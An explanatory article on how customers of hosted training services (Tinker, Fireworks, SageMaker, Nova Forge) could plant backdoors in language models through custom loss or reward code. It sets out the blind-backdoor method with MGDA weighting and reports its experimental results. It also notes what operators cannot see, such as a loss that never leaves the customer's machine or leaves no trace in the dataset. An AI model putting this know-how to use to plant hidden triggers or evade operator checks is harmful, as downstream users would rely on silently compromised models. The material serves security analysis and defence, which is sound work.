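# Backdoor risks in hosted custom-training services, and who counts as a malicious user

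## What does a hosted training service let its customers control?

A hosted training service is a cloud product that an organisation (the customer) uses to train or adapt a machine-learning model. The customer provides data and some instructions, and the company that runs the service (the operator) provides the processors and the software that coordinates them. Customers usually start with an existing base model, most often a large language model, and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from their own work.

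Services differ a good deal in how much of the training code they let customers write and how much of the training they let them watch. This affects security because training is one point at which someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal.

### How training changes a model

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which turn a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training repeats a short cycle. In the forward pass the model processes a batch of examples and produces its probabilities. A loss function, the formula that scores those outputs, reduces them to a single number, where lower is better. The training software then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight moved slightly.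 Last comes the update: every weight takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, the simplest update is

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The training cycle lowers whatever number the loss function returns, with no separate check on whether that number measures anything the eventual users would want.

For learning from example answers the standard choice is cross-entropy, which Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss functions in Tinker* implements as a weighted sum over tokens:

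L(θ) = −Σᵢ wᵢ log p(xᵢ)

Here log p(xᵢ) is the log-probability of token xᵢ, meaning the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The factor wᵢ is 1 for tokens the model should learn to produce and 0 for tokens that only provide context, such as the user's question. A correct token adds about 0.7 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and about 3 if the model gave it 0.05, so lowering the loss makes the example answers more likely.

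For tasks with no single right answer to imitate, customers use reinforcement learning, in which a piece of code called a reward function scores answers that the model produces. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* describes this process for Nova, Amazon's own family of models. For each prompt, the software generates several candidate answers, scores and ranks them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. A further constraint keeps the model close to its starting behaviour.

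Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the base model's weights and trains a small set of additional weights, called an adapter. Full-parameter training changes every weight. It costs more but, according to Snowflake's *Cortex Training*, can raise accuracy further on demanding tasks.

A run also produces intermediate outputs before it ends: loss values, log-probabilities, gradients, activations (the internal values a model computes while processing an input) and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Services differ in which of these they let customers see.

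### What counts as a backdoor

A backdoored model meets two conditions. On clean inputs it behaves almost exactly as an ordinary model would. On inputs that contain the trigger, it does what the attacker chose. The trigger can be any feature the model is able to pick up, for instance a rare word, a pattern of formatting or a topic. Write f for the ordinary model, g for the backdoored one, and T(x) for the input x with the trigger added. Then

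g(x) ≈ f(x) for clean x, and g(T(x)) = the attacker's chosen behaviour.

Ordinary benchmarks measure how well the first condition holds. Researchers usually measure the second by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code but leaves out a security check whenever a request names one particular project. A tester who does not know the name could run thousands of ordinary coding problems and find nothing. If the assistant always left out the check, somebody would notice within days, so limiting the flaw to requests that name the project gives the attacker more time.

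Conditional behaviour is normal. A company may train a model to adopt its house style when a prompt mentions its products, and that model, like a backdoored one, behaves ordinarily until a certain feature appears. With a backdoor, however, an attacker chose the behaviour and the people who rely on the model do not know about it. Neither fact can be read from the weights, so a backdoor is hard to recognise from the mathematics alone.

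### Three kinds of service

In dataset-upload fine-tuning, the customer sends examples and a few settings, and the operator controls the training procedure. OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning is a familiar example, though OpenAI is closing it. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already trained will stay available until OpenAI retires the base model. This suggests the weights stay with OpenAI, since customers with their own copies could keep using them after the base model was retired.

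Other operators still sell services of this kind. To customise a Nova model through SageMaker, the machine-learning platform of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a customer prepares data, picks a ready-made recipe, edits a configuration file and submits the job. AWS stores the resulting checkpoint in a bucket that it manages, and the customer can run evaluation jobs on the checkpoint. Fireworks, a company that hosts open models for other businesses, offers a similar service called Managed Training. According to Fireworks' *Own Your AI*, customers format their data and choose between supervised, preference and reinforcement training. If they choose reinforcement training, they also define the reward function. This gives customers some influence over the training signal even where the operator controls the rest of the procedure, so the boundary between the kinds of service is blurred.

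A training API lets the customer write far more of the training program. That program runs on an ordinary computer and calls each training step remotely, while the operator's graphics processors (GPUs) do the heavy arithmetic. Tinker is the clearest example. Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* lists four main calls: one computes gradients from the customer's data and loss function, one updates the weights, one draws text from the current model, and one saves its state. The customer therefore decides the order of the steps and can inspect the model between them. Tinker trains open-weight models (models whose weights their makers publish) with one billion to more than a trillion parameters, using only LoRA. Customers may download the trained weights for use elsewhere.

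A Tinker customer can choose a built-in loss function or write a custom one. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Primer* pages now list five built-in losses, including cross-entropy. According to the company's *Custom Loss Functions*, a custom loss receives the data and the model's log-probabilities and returns a single number. The function stays on the customer's machine, so the server never receives its code. The built-in losses also return per-token log-probabilities, so a customer can see them without writing a custom loss.

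Fireworks built a similar Training API and publishes a migration guide for Tinker users. According to Fireworks' *What is the Training API?*, the customer's Python process runs on their laptop and sends operations to remote GPUs. For a custom loss, those GPUs return log-probabilities for each token. The cheaper, shared version offers LoRA, and customers who want full-parameter training rent dedicated machines. During a run, customers can save snapshots of the model and test how each one behaves. Fireworks describes these snapshots as intended for its own serving system and does not mention downloading them. The data company Snowflake has a third such service in public preview.

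Access to these services is fairly open. Thinking Machines Lab ended its waitlist in December 2025, writing in its *Tinker* announcement that "Everybody can use Tinker now". Small jobs are also fairly cheap. An NVIDIA tutorial covers hosted reinforcement learning on Prime Intellect Lab, a service that provides a downloadable LoRA adapter. The tutorial's AI-generated summary gives the cost of 100 training steps as under $5.

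Custom training jobs give customers even more control, because the customer submits a complete program and the operator runs it on rented machines. AWS's *Train a Model with Amazon SageMaker* describes options within one product that give the customer increasing control. The customer can bring only data, pick an algorithm that AWS has built, or supply training scripts or a whole container, which packages a program with the software it depends on. Customers who supply scripts or a container define the loss and choose what to record in their own code. That code runs inside the training process, so it can save activations, gradients or a checkpoint at every step, even if the operator doesn't offer this as a feature.

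The customer's code writes its final files to a set directory, as AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output* instructs, and SageMaker then copies them off the machine. According to Paws' *Create Training Job*, a guide to the SageMaker interface for R users, the files go to a storage location the customer specifies, and the customer may use them outside SageMaker.

Google's Vertex AI became the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in the spring of 2026 (Campus Technology, *Google Intros New Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, 2026), but it still runs custom training jobs. According to Google Cloud's *Create a serverless training job*, the customer supplies a Python training application or a container image and can send the output to a storage bucket they can open. On Azure Machine Learning, the customer submits a folder of code and the command that starts it. Microsoft's guide to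 submitting these jobs shows the customer following the logs live, then registering the finished model in a workspace. Microsoft's *Train PyTorch models at scale with Azure Machine Learning* states that customers should be able to run any training script unchanged.

Amazon Nova Forge falls between these kinds of service. AWS launched it in December 2025 for organisations that want to start customising a Nova model at an earlier stage of training than fine-tuning allows. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), customers can start from checkpoints saved during Amazon's own pre-training, mid-training and post-training phases. They mix their own data with data that AWS has curated, and train with AWS's recipes. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova Forge* explains that the mixing is meant to stop the model from losing general skills and safety behaviour as it learns the new material.

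For reinforcement learning, Nova Forge connects to a reward function in the customer's own environment. AWS's examples are chemistry software that scores molecular designs and a robotics simulation that penalises collisions. The customer can also run the program that manages multi-turn exchanges between the model and its environment. When training ends, the customer imports the result as a private model into Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. Nova Forge customers can therefore start from an unusually early stage of the model's training and fully control the reward, although Amazon does not publish the model's weights.

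The table sets the services side by side. "Not stated" marks a point on which the operator's guide is silent.

| Service | Who writes the loss | Where the loss runs | Intermediate outputs the customer gets | Can the customer download the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI self-serve fine-tuning (closing) | Operator | Operator's machines | Not stated | Not stated; the model runs on OpenAI's service |
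| Nova recipes on SageMaker | Operator | Operator's machines | Trained checkpoint, for evaluation jobs | Not stated; the checkpoint sits in a bucket that AWS manages |
| Nova Forge | Operator, through recipes; the customer may write the reward function | Operator's machines; the reward function runs in the customer's environment | Sampled answers, which the reward function scores | Not stated; the customer imports the model into Bedrock |
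| Tinker | Customer, or a built-in choice | Customer's machine if custom, operator's if built-in | Log-probabilities, loss values, sampled text, checkpoints | Yes |
| Fireworks Training API | Customer, or a built-in choice | Customer's machine if custom, operator's if built-in | Log-probabilities, metrics, sampled text, snapshots | Not stated; snapshots feed Fireworks' own serving system |
| SageMaker AI, own script or container | Customer | Operator's machines, inside the customer's code | Whatever the code records | Yes, from the customer's storage |
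| Google custom jobs (formerly Vertex AI) | Customer | Operator's machines, inside the customer's code | Whatever the code records | Yes, from the customer's storage |
| Azure Machine Learning jobs | Customer | Operator's machines, inside the customer's code | Live logs, and whatever the code records | Not stated; the customer registers the model in a workspace |

A customer who can write their own loss can't necessarily look inside the model. On Tinker, a customer may write almost any formula, but it works on log-probabilities and has no access to activations. A custom job removes both limits. Where the loss runs also matters to the operator, who can read a customer's program only if it is on the operator's machines.

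### Why customers write their own losses

Most reasons for wanting a custom loss are ordinary. The main example in Tinker's documentation is preference training. People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a perfect answer, so the training data are pairs of answers, and the loss has to compare the two answers in each pair. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Thinking Machines Lab suggests as a practical use, each answer gets a score s, and the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is σ(s_A − s_B). The function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability for the answer people actually preferred.

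Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate score and uses the model's own log-probabilities. If y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ the rejected one, p_ref the model before training and β a constant, the loss for one pair is

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺) − log p_ref(y⁺) − log p(y⁻) + log p_ref(y⁻) ] )

Training therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one than it was under the starting model. Plain cross-entropy cannot express this comparison because it scores each answer separately. An honest customer needs to see log-probabilities because the formula takes them as inputs.

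The same documentation includes a smaller case involving multiple-choice questions. Suppose the correct answer is B, and a model gives the letters A to D probabilities of 0.02, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01, with the remaining 0.90 spread over other ways of beginning its reply. Cross-entropy would penalise the model heavily for giving B a probability of only 0.06. A loss that counts only the four letters would score B at 0.06 out of 0.10, or 60 per cent, and so concentrate the training on the choice between them.

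Research groups also want to try new reinforcement-learning objectives, which appear regularly in the field; GRPO and DAPO are two examples. Fireworks sells its API to them with the line "The platform has no opinion on your objective." Thinking Machines Lab asks customers to send in any custom loss they find generally useful so that it can add the loss to its supported options. An operator that treated an unfamiliar loss as a warning sign would be suspecting the customers it built the product for.

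### The parties to a training job

In Snowflake's tutorial *Own Your Intelligence*, a fictional distributor called Northwind Supply Co. wants a model that decides when to reorder stock. Someone at the company opens a notebook (an interactive document that runs code), trains Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 200 of Northwind's past decisions, compares the result with the base model on 20 other products, saves a checkpoint and deploys the model.

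Northwind is the customer, the organisation whose account submits the job. The person with the notebook is a Northwind employee. Snowflake, the operator, deals with Northwind's account, but the employee chooses the data and writes the loss, perhaps without a colleague reading either. Some of Snowflake's own employees presumably administer the machines that run the job. The model supplier is whoever publishes the base model, here Alibaba, which develops Qwen. A firm that sells customised models is also a model supplier, so a customer in one transaction can be a supplier in another.

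Sometimes the company that operates the training service also supplies the model. AWS does both when a customer trains Nova. Thinking Machines Lab, which operates Tinker, also became a model supplier in July 2026, when it released its own model and offered it for fine-tuning on the service (Thinking Machines Lab, *Inkling*, 2026). The customer then has to trust one company for both the starting weights and the machines that change them.

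An insider is a person with legitimate access at the customer, the operator or the model supplier who misuses it, and an outsider is an attacker with no legitimate role in the job. Authors disagree about which of these people the phrase "malicious user" covers. Downstream users are the people and programs that rely on the finished model, and they usually had no part in training it. At Northwind they are the planners, who receive a decision and a short note for each product. They do not see the 200 examples, the loss function or the training logs, and if the model carried a backdoor, their stock orders would go wrong.

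## How can a loss function plant a backdoor?

A person who can change the loss function can train the model on a second task without changing the dataset. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020) turned this into a working attack in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*. Earlier researchers had mostly studied attackers who add doctored examples to the training data, or who train a model themselves and pass it on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attacker changes only the code that computes the loss.

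The attack is called blind because the attacker never sees it run and has no access to the training examples, the training settings or the finished model. The attacker knows only the task, the general kind of data and the likely types of model. A customer of a hosted training service is in a much stronger position because they choose the data, watch the run and can try again if it goes badly.

In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) sorted backdoor attacks into six categories, one of which is tampering with training code. They judged that this category assumes the least about the attacker's access and could reach the most victims. Reaching that many victims depends on tampered code spreading through shared training libraries. A customer who writes a loss for one job could use the same mechanism, but the judgments about access and reach don't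 apply to that case.

### A second objective inside the loss

For each batch of examples, the altered code first computes the ordinary loss, here called the main-task loss. It then takes examples from the batch, adds the trigger to them, and swaps the correct answers for the ones the attacker wants. It runs the model on these made-up examples and computes a second loss from the results. Finally it returns a weighted sum of the two:

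ℓ = α₀ ℓ_m + α₁ ℓ_b

The terms are as follows.

- ℓ_m = L(f(x), y) is the main-task loss. It compares the model's output f(x) on a normal input x with the correct answer y.
- ℓ_b = L(f(T(x)), y*) is the backdoor loss. It compares the output on the triggered input T(x) with the attacker's chosen answer y*.
- α₀ and α₁ are weights, neither of them negative, that add up to 1. They set how much each objective counts.

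Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov added an optional third term to the sum in the same way, to get backdoored models past the detection methods of the time.

The altered code never touches the model's weights. It hands back one number, as an honest loss function does, and the unmodified training program works out the gradient and makes the update. Because the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients,

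∇ℓ = α₀ ∇ℓ_m + α₁ ∇ℓ_b

every update moves the model partly towards the main task and partly towards the backdoor. The triggered inputs exist only in memory while the program processes the batch.

A model can learn both the main task and the backdoor task because they conflict only on inputs that contain the trigger. For example, an image classifier might be trained to label any photograph with a certain pixel pattern "hen". On a photograph of a dog without the pattern, the backdoor objective does not apply, so the model can answer "dog". When the pattern is added, the main objective rewards "dog" and the backdoor objective rewards "hen". If the pattern almost never occurs in ordinary photographs, the model loses very little accuracy by learning this exception. If the pattern were common, the two tasks would conflict on many ordinary inputs and the model could not do well at both.

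The attack also needs loss code that can generate its own inputs and run the model on them. Code inside a training program can usually do this, but whether a customer's loss code can do it through a remote service depends on how the operator built the service.

### How the attack sets the weights

If α₁, the weight on the backdoor loss, is too small, the model doesn't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model does worse on its main task and somebody may notice. An attacker who controls the whole training run can try several values and keep the best, but a blind attacker has to write the code before seeing the data or the model, and the right values depend on both. The right values also change during training, because a model that is already good at its main task starts with a low main-task loss and a high backdoor loss, and the gap closes as it learns the trigger.

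Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had the code choose the weight of each loss during training. They used the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), a method for training one model on several conflicting tasks. According to *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), the original version dates from 2012 and required too much computation for neural networks. Sener and Koltun made it practical in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), and the blind attack uses their solver.

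The method computes a separate gradient for each loss. With g₁ for the main task and g₂ for the backdoor, it picks the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

minimise ‖α₀ g₁ + α₁ g₂‖², with α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither weight below 0

A short gradient may seem an odd thing to want, since longer gradients change the model faster. The reason is geometric. Picture each gradient as an arrow from the same starting point. As the weight shifts from one gradient to the other, the tip of the combined arrow slides along the straight line between the tips of g₁ and g₂. At the point on that line nearest the start, the combined arrow usually meets the line at a right angle, and it then points equally far in the direction of both gradients. A small step against it therefore lowers both losses. (If the nearest point is one end of the line, the method uses that gradient alone, which already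 lowers both.)

For two tasks Sener and Koltun give a direct formula for the weight on g₁:

α₀ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₁ − g₂‖²

If the result falls outside the range from 0 to 1, the method uses the nearer end of that range.

Suppose a model has only two weights, with g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−1, 2). The product g₁·g₂ is −1, so the tasks conflict slightly, and a step that follows one gradient alone makes the other loss a little worse. Here g₂ − g₁ = (−4, 1). Its product with g₂ is 4 + 2 = 6 and its squared length is 16 + 1 = 17, so the weight on g₁ is 6/17, about 0.35, and the weight on g₂ is 11/17. The combined gradient is

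(6/17)(3, 1) + (11/17)(−1, 2) = (7/17, 28/17) ≈ (0.41, 1.65)

Its dot product with both g₁ and g₂ is 49/17, about 2.88. The update subtracts the gradient, so with a step size of 0.01 each loss falls by about 0.029.

Fixed weights would also have worked here, since any weight on g₁ between 1/11 and 5/6 lowers both losses at this point, including an even split. But they can fail when the gradients change. Suppose the model has nearly learned its main task, so g₁ shrinks to (0.3, 0.1) while g₂ stays the same. An attacker who had fixed the weight on g₁ at 6/17 would now make the main task slightly worse with every step. MGDA would raise that weight to about 0.96, and both losses would keep falling.

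Eventually the shortest combined gradient may have length zero. At that point no small step improves both losses at once, and the model has reached some trade-off between them. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that MGDA can settle at any of the possible trade-offs, without explicit control over which one. In principle, a blind attacker could therefore end up with a weak backdoor, or with a model that performs visibly worse on its main task.

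### What the 2020 experiments found

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the attack on three image tasks and one text task, compared each backdoored model with an ordinary one, and found that the balance favored the attacker.

| Main task | Trigger and planted behaviour | Clean accuracy, ordinary → backdoored | Attack success rate, ordinary → backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (ImageNet), trained from scratch | Nine-pixel pattern; answer "hen" | 65.3% → 65.3% | 0% → 99% |
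| Recognising objects (ImageNet), fine-tuned | Nine-pixel pattern; answer "hen" | 69.1% → 69.1% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects (ImageNet), fine-tuned | One pixel; answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.9% | 0% → 99% |
| Recognising objects (ImageNet), fine-tuned | A toy in the scene; answer "hen" | 69.1% → 68.7% | 0% → 99% |
| Reading two-digit numbers (MultiMNIST) | Pixel patterns; add or multiply the digits | 95.8% → 96.0% | 1% → 95% |
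| Counting faces (PIPA photographs) | One pixel; identify the person | 87.3% → 86.9% | 4% → 62% |
| Judging film reviews (IMDb) | The name "Ed Wood"; answer "positive" | 91.4% → 91.3% | 53% → 98% |

ImageNet contains about 1.28 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. The four ImageNet rows show that a model can have a backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, at least when the planted behaviour is as simple as always giving one answer.

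The next two tasks were more demanding. In the number-reading test, one pattern made the model add the two digits and another made it multiply them, so an image of 73 came out as 10 or 21. (The 1 per cent in the table is for multiplication. An ordinary model already matched the sum about 10 per cent of the time, because a one-digit number equals the sum of its digits.) In the face-counting test, a model that should have counted the people in a photograph instead reported which of four chosen individuals was there, and did so correctly 62 per cent of the time. For that backdoor, the attacker's code also had to get the correct identities from the photographs' metadata or from its own classifier.

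The film-review test comes closest to today's hosted fine-tuning. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov took an 82-million-parameter version of the language model RoBERTa and fine-tuned it on 10,000 reviews to sort them into positive and negative. The backdoored model classed 98 per cent of reviews that mentioned Ed Wood, a director reputed to be the worst in history, as positive. The attacker did not need to write or edit the reviews. The backdoor's effect is smaller than the 98 per cent suggests, since the ordinary model already classed 53 per cent of these reviews as positive, presumably because about half of all the reviews were positive.

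Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov calculate that an attacked batch needs one more forward pass than an ordinary batch and two more backward passes, which compute the gradients. To reduce this extra computation, they also tried altering only a tenth of the batches, replacing half the examples in each altered batch with triggered ones. In tests on the film-review model, clean accuracy ranged from 90.4 to 91.2 per cent with this version, against 90.7 to 91.4 per cent without any attack.

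They doubted that users would notice the extra time and memory, since both vary widely with hardware and batch size. A cloud operator that runs many similar jobs on the same hardware may find it easier to notice, because it can compare them.

The evidence that MGDA beats fixed weights is weaker. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov compared the two on the number-reading model, which has three losses to balance, using a fixed weight of one third on each. Clean accuracy was 96.0 per cent with MGDA and 94.5 per cent with fixed weights. Success at multiplying was 95.5 against 94.0 per cent, and at adding 95.2 against 93.1 per cent. They describe the gain in clean accuracy as 3 per cent or more, but the gain in these figures is about half that. They report only one fixed setting, which was untuned and still produced a working backdoor. Fixed weights can therefore work, but they are risky for an attacker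 who cannot check the result.

### What later work kept and what it changed

The experiments' measurements are now mostly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards and, apart from the film-review model, only classified images. The idea of adding a second objective to the loss is still much more relevant.

Researchers in multi-task learning have since questioned whether methods like MGDA justify their complexity. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, found that adding up the losses worked as well as the complicated methods or better when combined with standard techniques for stabilising training. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) reached a similar conclusion for well-chosen fixed loss weights across language and vision tasks, but finding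 good weights took an extremely large amount of computation.

Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, defended specialised methods, though not MGDA in particular. In their first test, a model had to classify one handwritten digit and reconstruct another. The model trained with MGDA did about 6 per cent worse on average than models trained on a single task, compared with 9 per cent worse for simply adding the losses and 2 per cent worse for the best method. On harder problems, several newer methods clearly beat simple addition. Fixed weights came close to the best method on all three problems where they were tried, but Gama and Grassi had obtained those weights by first running a specialised method. None of their tests involved language models.

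A blind attacker still has a reason to use MGDA, because it can't search for good loss weights through trial runs. A customer can run the same small job several times with different weights and keep the best model. A malicious customer therefore has little need for MGDA, and an operator that looked for MGDA as a sign of an attack would miss this simpler method.

Other researchers gave the attacker more control over the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which tested 20 attacks against 32 defences, separates attacks that only change the data from attacks that control training, and puts the blind attack in the second group. Several methods in that group, such as LIRA and WaNet, learn the trigger together with the model's weights. The paper defines attackers in this group as controlling both the training process and the data. A blind attacker has much less control than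 that, but the definition fairly describes a customer who submits a custom training job.

In *Spinning Language Models*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) changed what the backdoor loss measures. They wanted a summarising model that would write a favourable summary of any article mentioning a chosen name, and an ordinary summary of everything else. The attacker has no single answer y* to train towards, because every article needs its own summary. Someone would have to write favourable summaries for many articles, and generating them automatically would require the model the attacker is trying to build.

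They used a second model as a judge. If φ is a model that labels text as positive or negative, and z is the label the attacker wants, the backdoor loss becomes

ℓ_b = L(φ(f(T(x))), z)

A summarising model produces a probability for every possible next word, but the judge takes actual words as input, and choosing a word breaks the chain of calculations that the gradient depends on. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov instead gave the judge a blend of all the possible words, weighted by their probabilities, so the gradient could pass from the judge's output back to the summarising model.

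This raised the models' scores on the attacker's objective by 20 to 30 per cent, while standard measures of summary quality stayed largely unchanged. The summaries were still plausible accounts of their articles, which makes this sort of backdoor harder to spot than one that labels a photograph of a dog "hen". It only works on tasks with several acceptable answers.

It is uncertain how well any of this carries over to current models. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, re-tested a range of published attacks under the same conditions and found that success depended heavily on the model and did not rise steadily with its size. Attacks that edit weights directly were much less effective on modern open models than on earlier ones. In earlier work, one backdoor had transferred almost perfectly between languages in larger models, but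 it failed completely in models with one to four billion parameters. These attacks differ from the blind one, but the results are a good reason not to expect a 99 per cent success rate from 2020 to hold for a large language model today.

### How a custom loss compares with poisoned examples

Much of what a malicious loss does, poisoned training examples do as well. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023) describes an attacker who supplies data and has no influence over training. The developer trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples with an ordinary loss, and that loss splits into two parts. If a fraction r of the examples are poisoned and the program averages over all of them, then

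L = (1 − r) L_clean + r L_poisoned

This is the combined loss with r in place of α₁. Poisoning 1 per cent of the data is like giving the backdoor a weight of 0.01, and adding more poisoned examples raises the weight.

An attacker who controls the dataset does not need a custom loss if they can write down both the triggered inputs and the answers those inputs should produce. For example, a malicious employee at the customer could make the coding assistant leave out a security check for one project. The employee could put the backdoor into the training examples and submit them through an ordinary dataset-upload service, so the operator could not prevent this by banning custom losses.

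A custom loss is more useful than data poisoning when the attacker can't easily alter the training data. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov give the example of images from secure cameras, which an attacker could hardly alter. A custom loss also helps when suitable examples don't exist, as with the favourable summaries, or when the attacker wants to shape the model's internal values as well as its answers. It can also adjust the balance between the two tasks during training, whereas a poisoned dataset fixes the proportion at the start.

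The two routes also require control of different things. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) distinguishes data poisoning, where the attacker controls only the training data, from model poisoning, where the attacker can manipulate the training process. A data poisoner outside the organisation has to persuade somebody to use the data. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), the attacker does this by releasing a benchmark with training data that improves a model's score on it. The attack counts as a success only if the score goes up and the backdoor works.

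Poisoned examples in a dataset have to pass any checks the developer makes. For program code, *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring* (2026) gives three conditions: the poisoned program must still compile, it must behave as the original did, and its trigger must be rare in natural code. Examples made inside a loss function never go through data checks, so the first two conditions don't apply. The trigger still has to be rare, or ordinary users will set it off by accident.

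The attacker does, however, need a way to change the loss. A dataset-upload service doesn't provide one, but a training API or a custom training job gives it to every customer. Fine-tuning researchers have studied this route less. Li and colleagues list four kinds of access an attacker may have: manipulating the training data, reading and changing the weights directly, distributing a malicious adapter, and uploading data to a fine-tuning service whose inner workings the attacker can't see. Data manipulation is the most common assumption in the work they survey. None of the four quite describes a customer who writes the loss while the operator holds the weights.

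Data poisoning and a malicious loss also leave different evidence. Poisoned examples stay in the stored dataset, where an auditor can look for them and perhaps trace who supplied them. A malicious loss leaves its trigger and false answers in source code, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov accept that a careful reader could find them there. But the reader needs the code, and on Tinker a custom loss never leaves the customer's machine. While the job runs, the extra passes also change the computational graph (the record of operations from the inputs to the loss), which a defender could compare with a trusted copy.

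After the run ends and someone deletes the code, the backdoor remains in the weights, but the dataset contains no trace of it. An investigator who retrained the model on the same data with a standard loss would get a clean model.

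## What can a custom loss or reward do through a training API?

In the blind attack, the altered loss code made its own triggered inputs and ran the model on them. A loss function on a training API can't do this by itself, because it runs on the customer's machine while the model runs on the operator's. How much a custom loss can do, and how much of it the operator can see, depends on what is sent between the two machines.

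### How the remote procedure works

Tinker handles custom losses through a call named forward_backward_custom. Thinking Machines Lab describes five steps:

1. The customer's program prepares the data: the input tokens and the target tokens whose log-probabilities the loss needs.
2. The server runs the model forward and returns those log-probabilities.
3. The customer's machine passes them to the custom loss function, which returns a single number.
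4. The customer's machine works out the derivatives, meaning how much that number would change if each log-probability moved slightly.
5. The server runs the model again with a simpler loss built from those derivatives, and computes the gradient for the model's weights.

The simpler loss multiplies each log-probability by the derivative of the customer's function with respect to that log-probability, then sums the results. It is linear in the log-probabilities even if the customer's function is not, but it has the same gradient.

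The chain rule explains why. Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the log-probability of target token i when the model has weights θ, and F for the customer's loss. F depends on the weights only through the log-probabilities, so

∇F = Σᵢ (∂F/∂ℓᵢ) ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

Let cᵢ be the value of ∂F/∂ℓᵢ at the current weights, and hold it constant. The simpler loss and its gradient are then

S(θ) = Σᵢ cᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), and ∇S = Σᵢ cᵢ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

The two gradients are identical. Cross-entropy is −Σᵢ wᵢ ℓᵢ(θ), so the server can use its ordinary cross-entropy code with token weights wᵢ = −cᵢ.

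The simplest custom loss in Tinker's documentation is the sum of the squared log-probabilities. Suppose there are two target tokens with log-probabilities of −1 and −3 (probabilities of about 0.37 and 0.05). The loss is 1 + 9 = 10. For a log-probability ℓ, the derivative of ℓ² is 2ℓ, so the derivatives are −2 and −6, and the cross-entropy weights are their negatives, 2 and 6. Training will make both tokens more likely, with three times the weight on the less likely one.

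The simpler loss is 2 + 18 = 20 and the customer's loss is 10, but only the slope affects the update. If a small step moves the log-probabilities to −0.99 and −2.98, the customer's loss falls by 0.1395 and the simpler loss by 0.14. The derivatives have changed to −1.98 and −5.96, so the two machines have to repeat the exchange at every step.

According to Thinking Machines Lab, a custom loss needs 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in one and can take up to three times as long. An ordinary step has one forward and one backward pass, and a custom loss adds a second forward pass. If forward and backward passes need about the same computation, this would explain the 1.5. The longer wait comes from how the server schedules these operations.

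Fireworks' version works the same way, and Fireworks AI's *Loss Functions* gives the same two overhead figures. It also warns that the loss must be differentiable (have a usable slope) with respect to the log-probabilities, since otherwise the gradients will be zero and the model will learn nothing.

### What the operator sees of a custom loss

None of these guides discusses security, so the consequences for an operator have to be inferred from the procedure. Tinkex, a client library that reproduces the Python procedure in the Elixir programming language, lists what goes back to the server for each example: the original input, the target tokens, and a weight for each token equal to minus the derivative. The customer's function is not on the list. The operator therefore knows which text the customer is training on, which tokens the training makes more or less likely, and how strongly, but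 not the rule that produced the weights.

An operator cannot recover that rule from a single step. If it receives the weights 2 and 6, it cannot tell whether the customer squared the log-probabilities or fixed the weights at those values. Over many steps it could tell the difference, because squaring the log-probabilities would produce weights that shrink as the tokens become more likely. Even if the operator guessed the formula correctly, it would not know the customer's purpose.

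Unusual weights are also poor evidence of an attack. Fireworks' example sets the DPO loss's constant β to 0.1. At the first step, when the model is still identical to the reference model, this loss gives every token of the preferred answer a weight of 0.05 and every token of the rejected answer a weight of −0.05. The sizes change as training proceeds. An honest customer may therefore send weights that are small, sometimes negative, and different at every step.

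The extra running time also does little to reveal a hidden second objective, because every custom loss needs the second forward pass. A customer with such an objective only has to add some more examples to each batch.

The server can train only on tokens it receives, so a customer who wants the model to respond to a trigger has to send inputs that contain the trigger, along with the outputs they should produce. An operator that stored every request would therefore have a record of the poisoned examples and their weights, even if the customer later deleted the loss function. The blind attack would not leave this record, because its poisoned inputs existed only in memory.

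Such a record would be hard to use. It would contain customers' confidential data, which many of them would not want the operator to keep. Whoever searched it would also need to know roughly what to look for. For the coding assistant that leaves out a security check, the poisoned examples are code without the check, which is also true of plenty of ordinary code.

### What a loss on log-probabilities cannot reach

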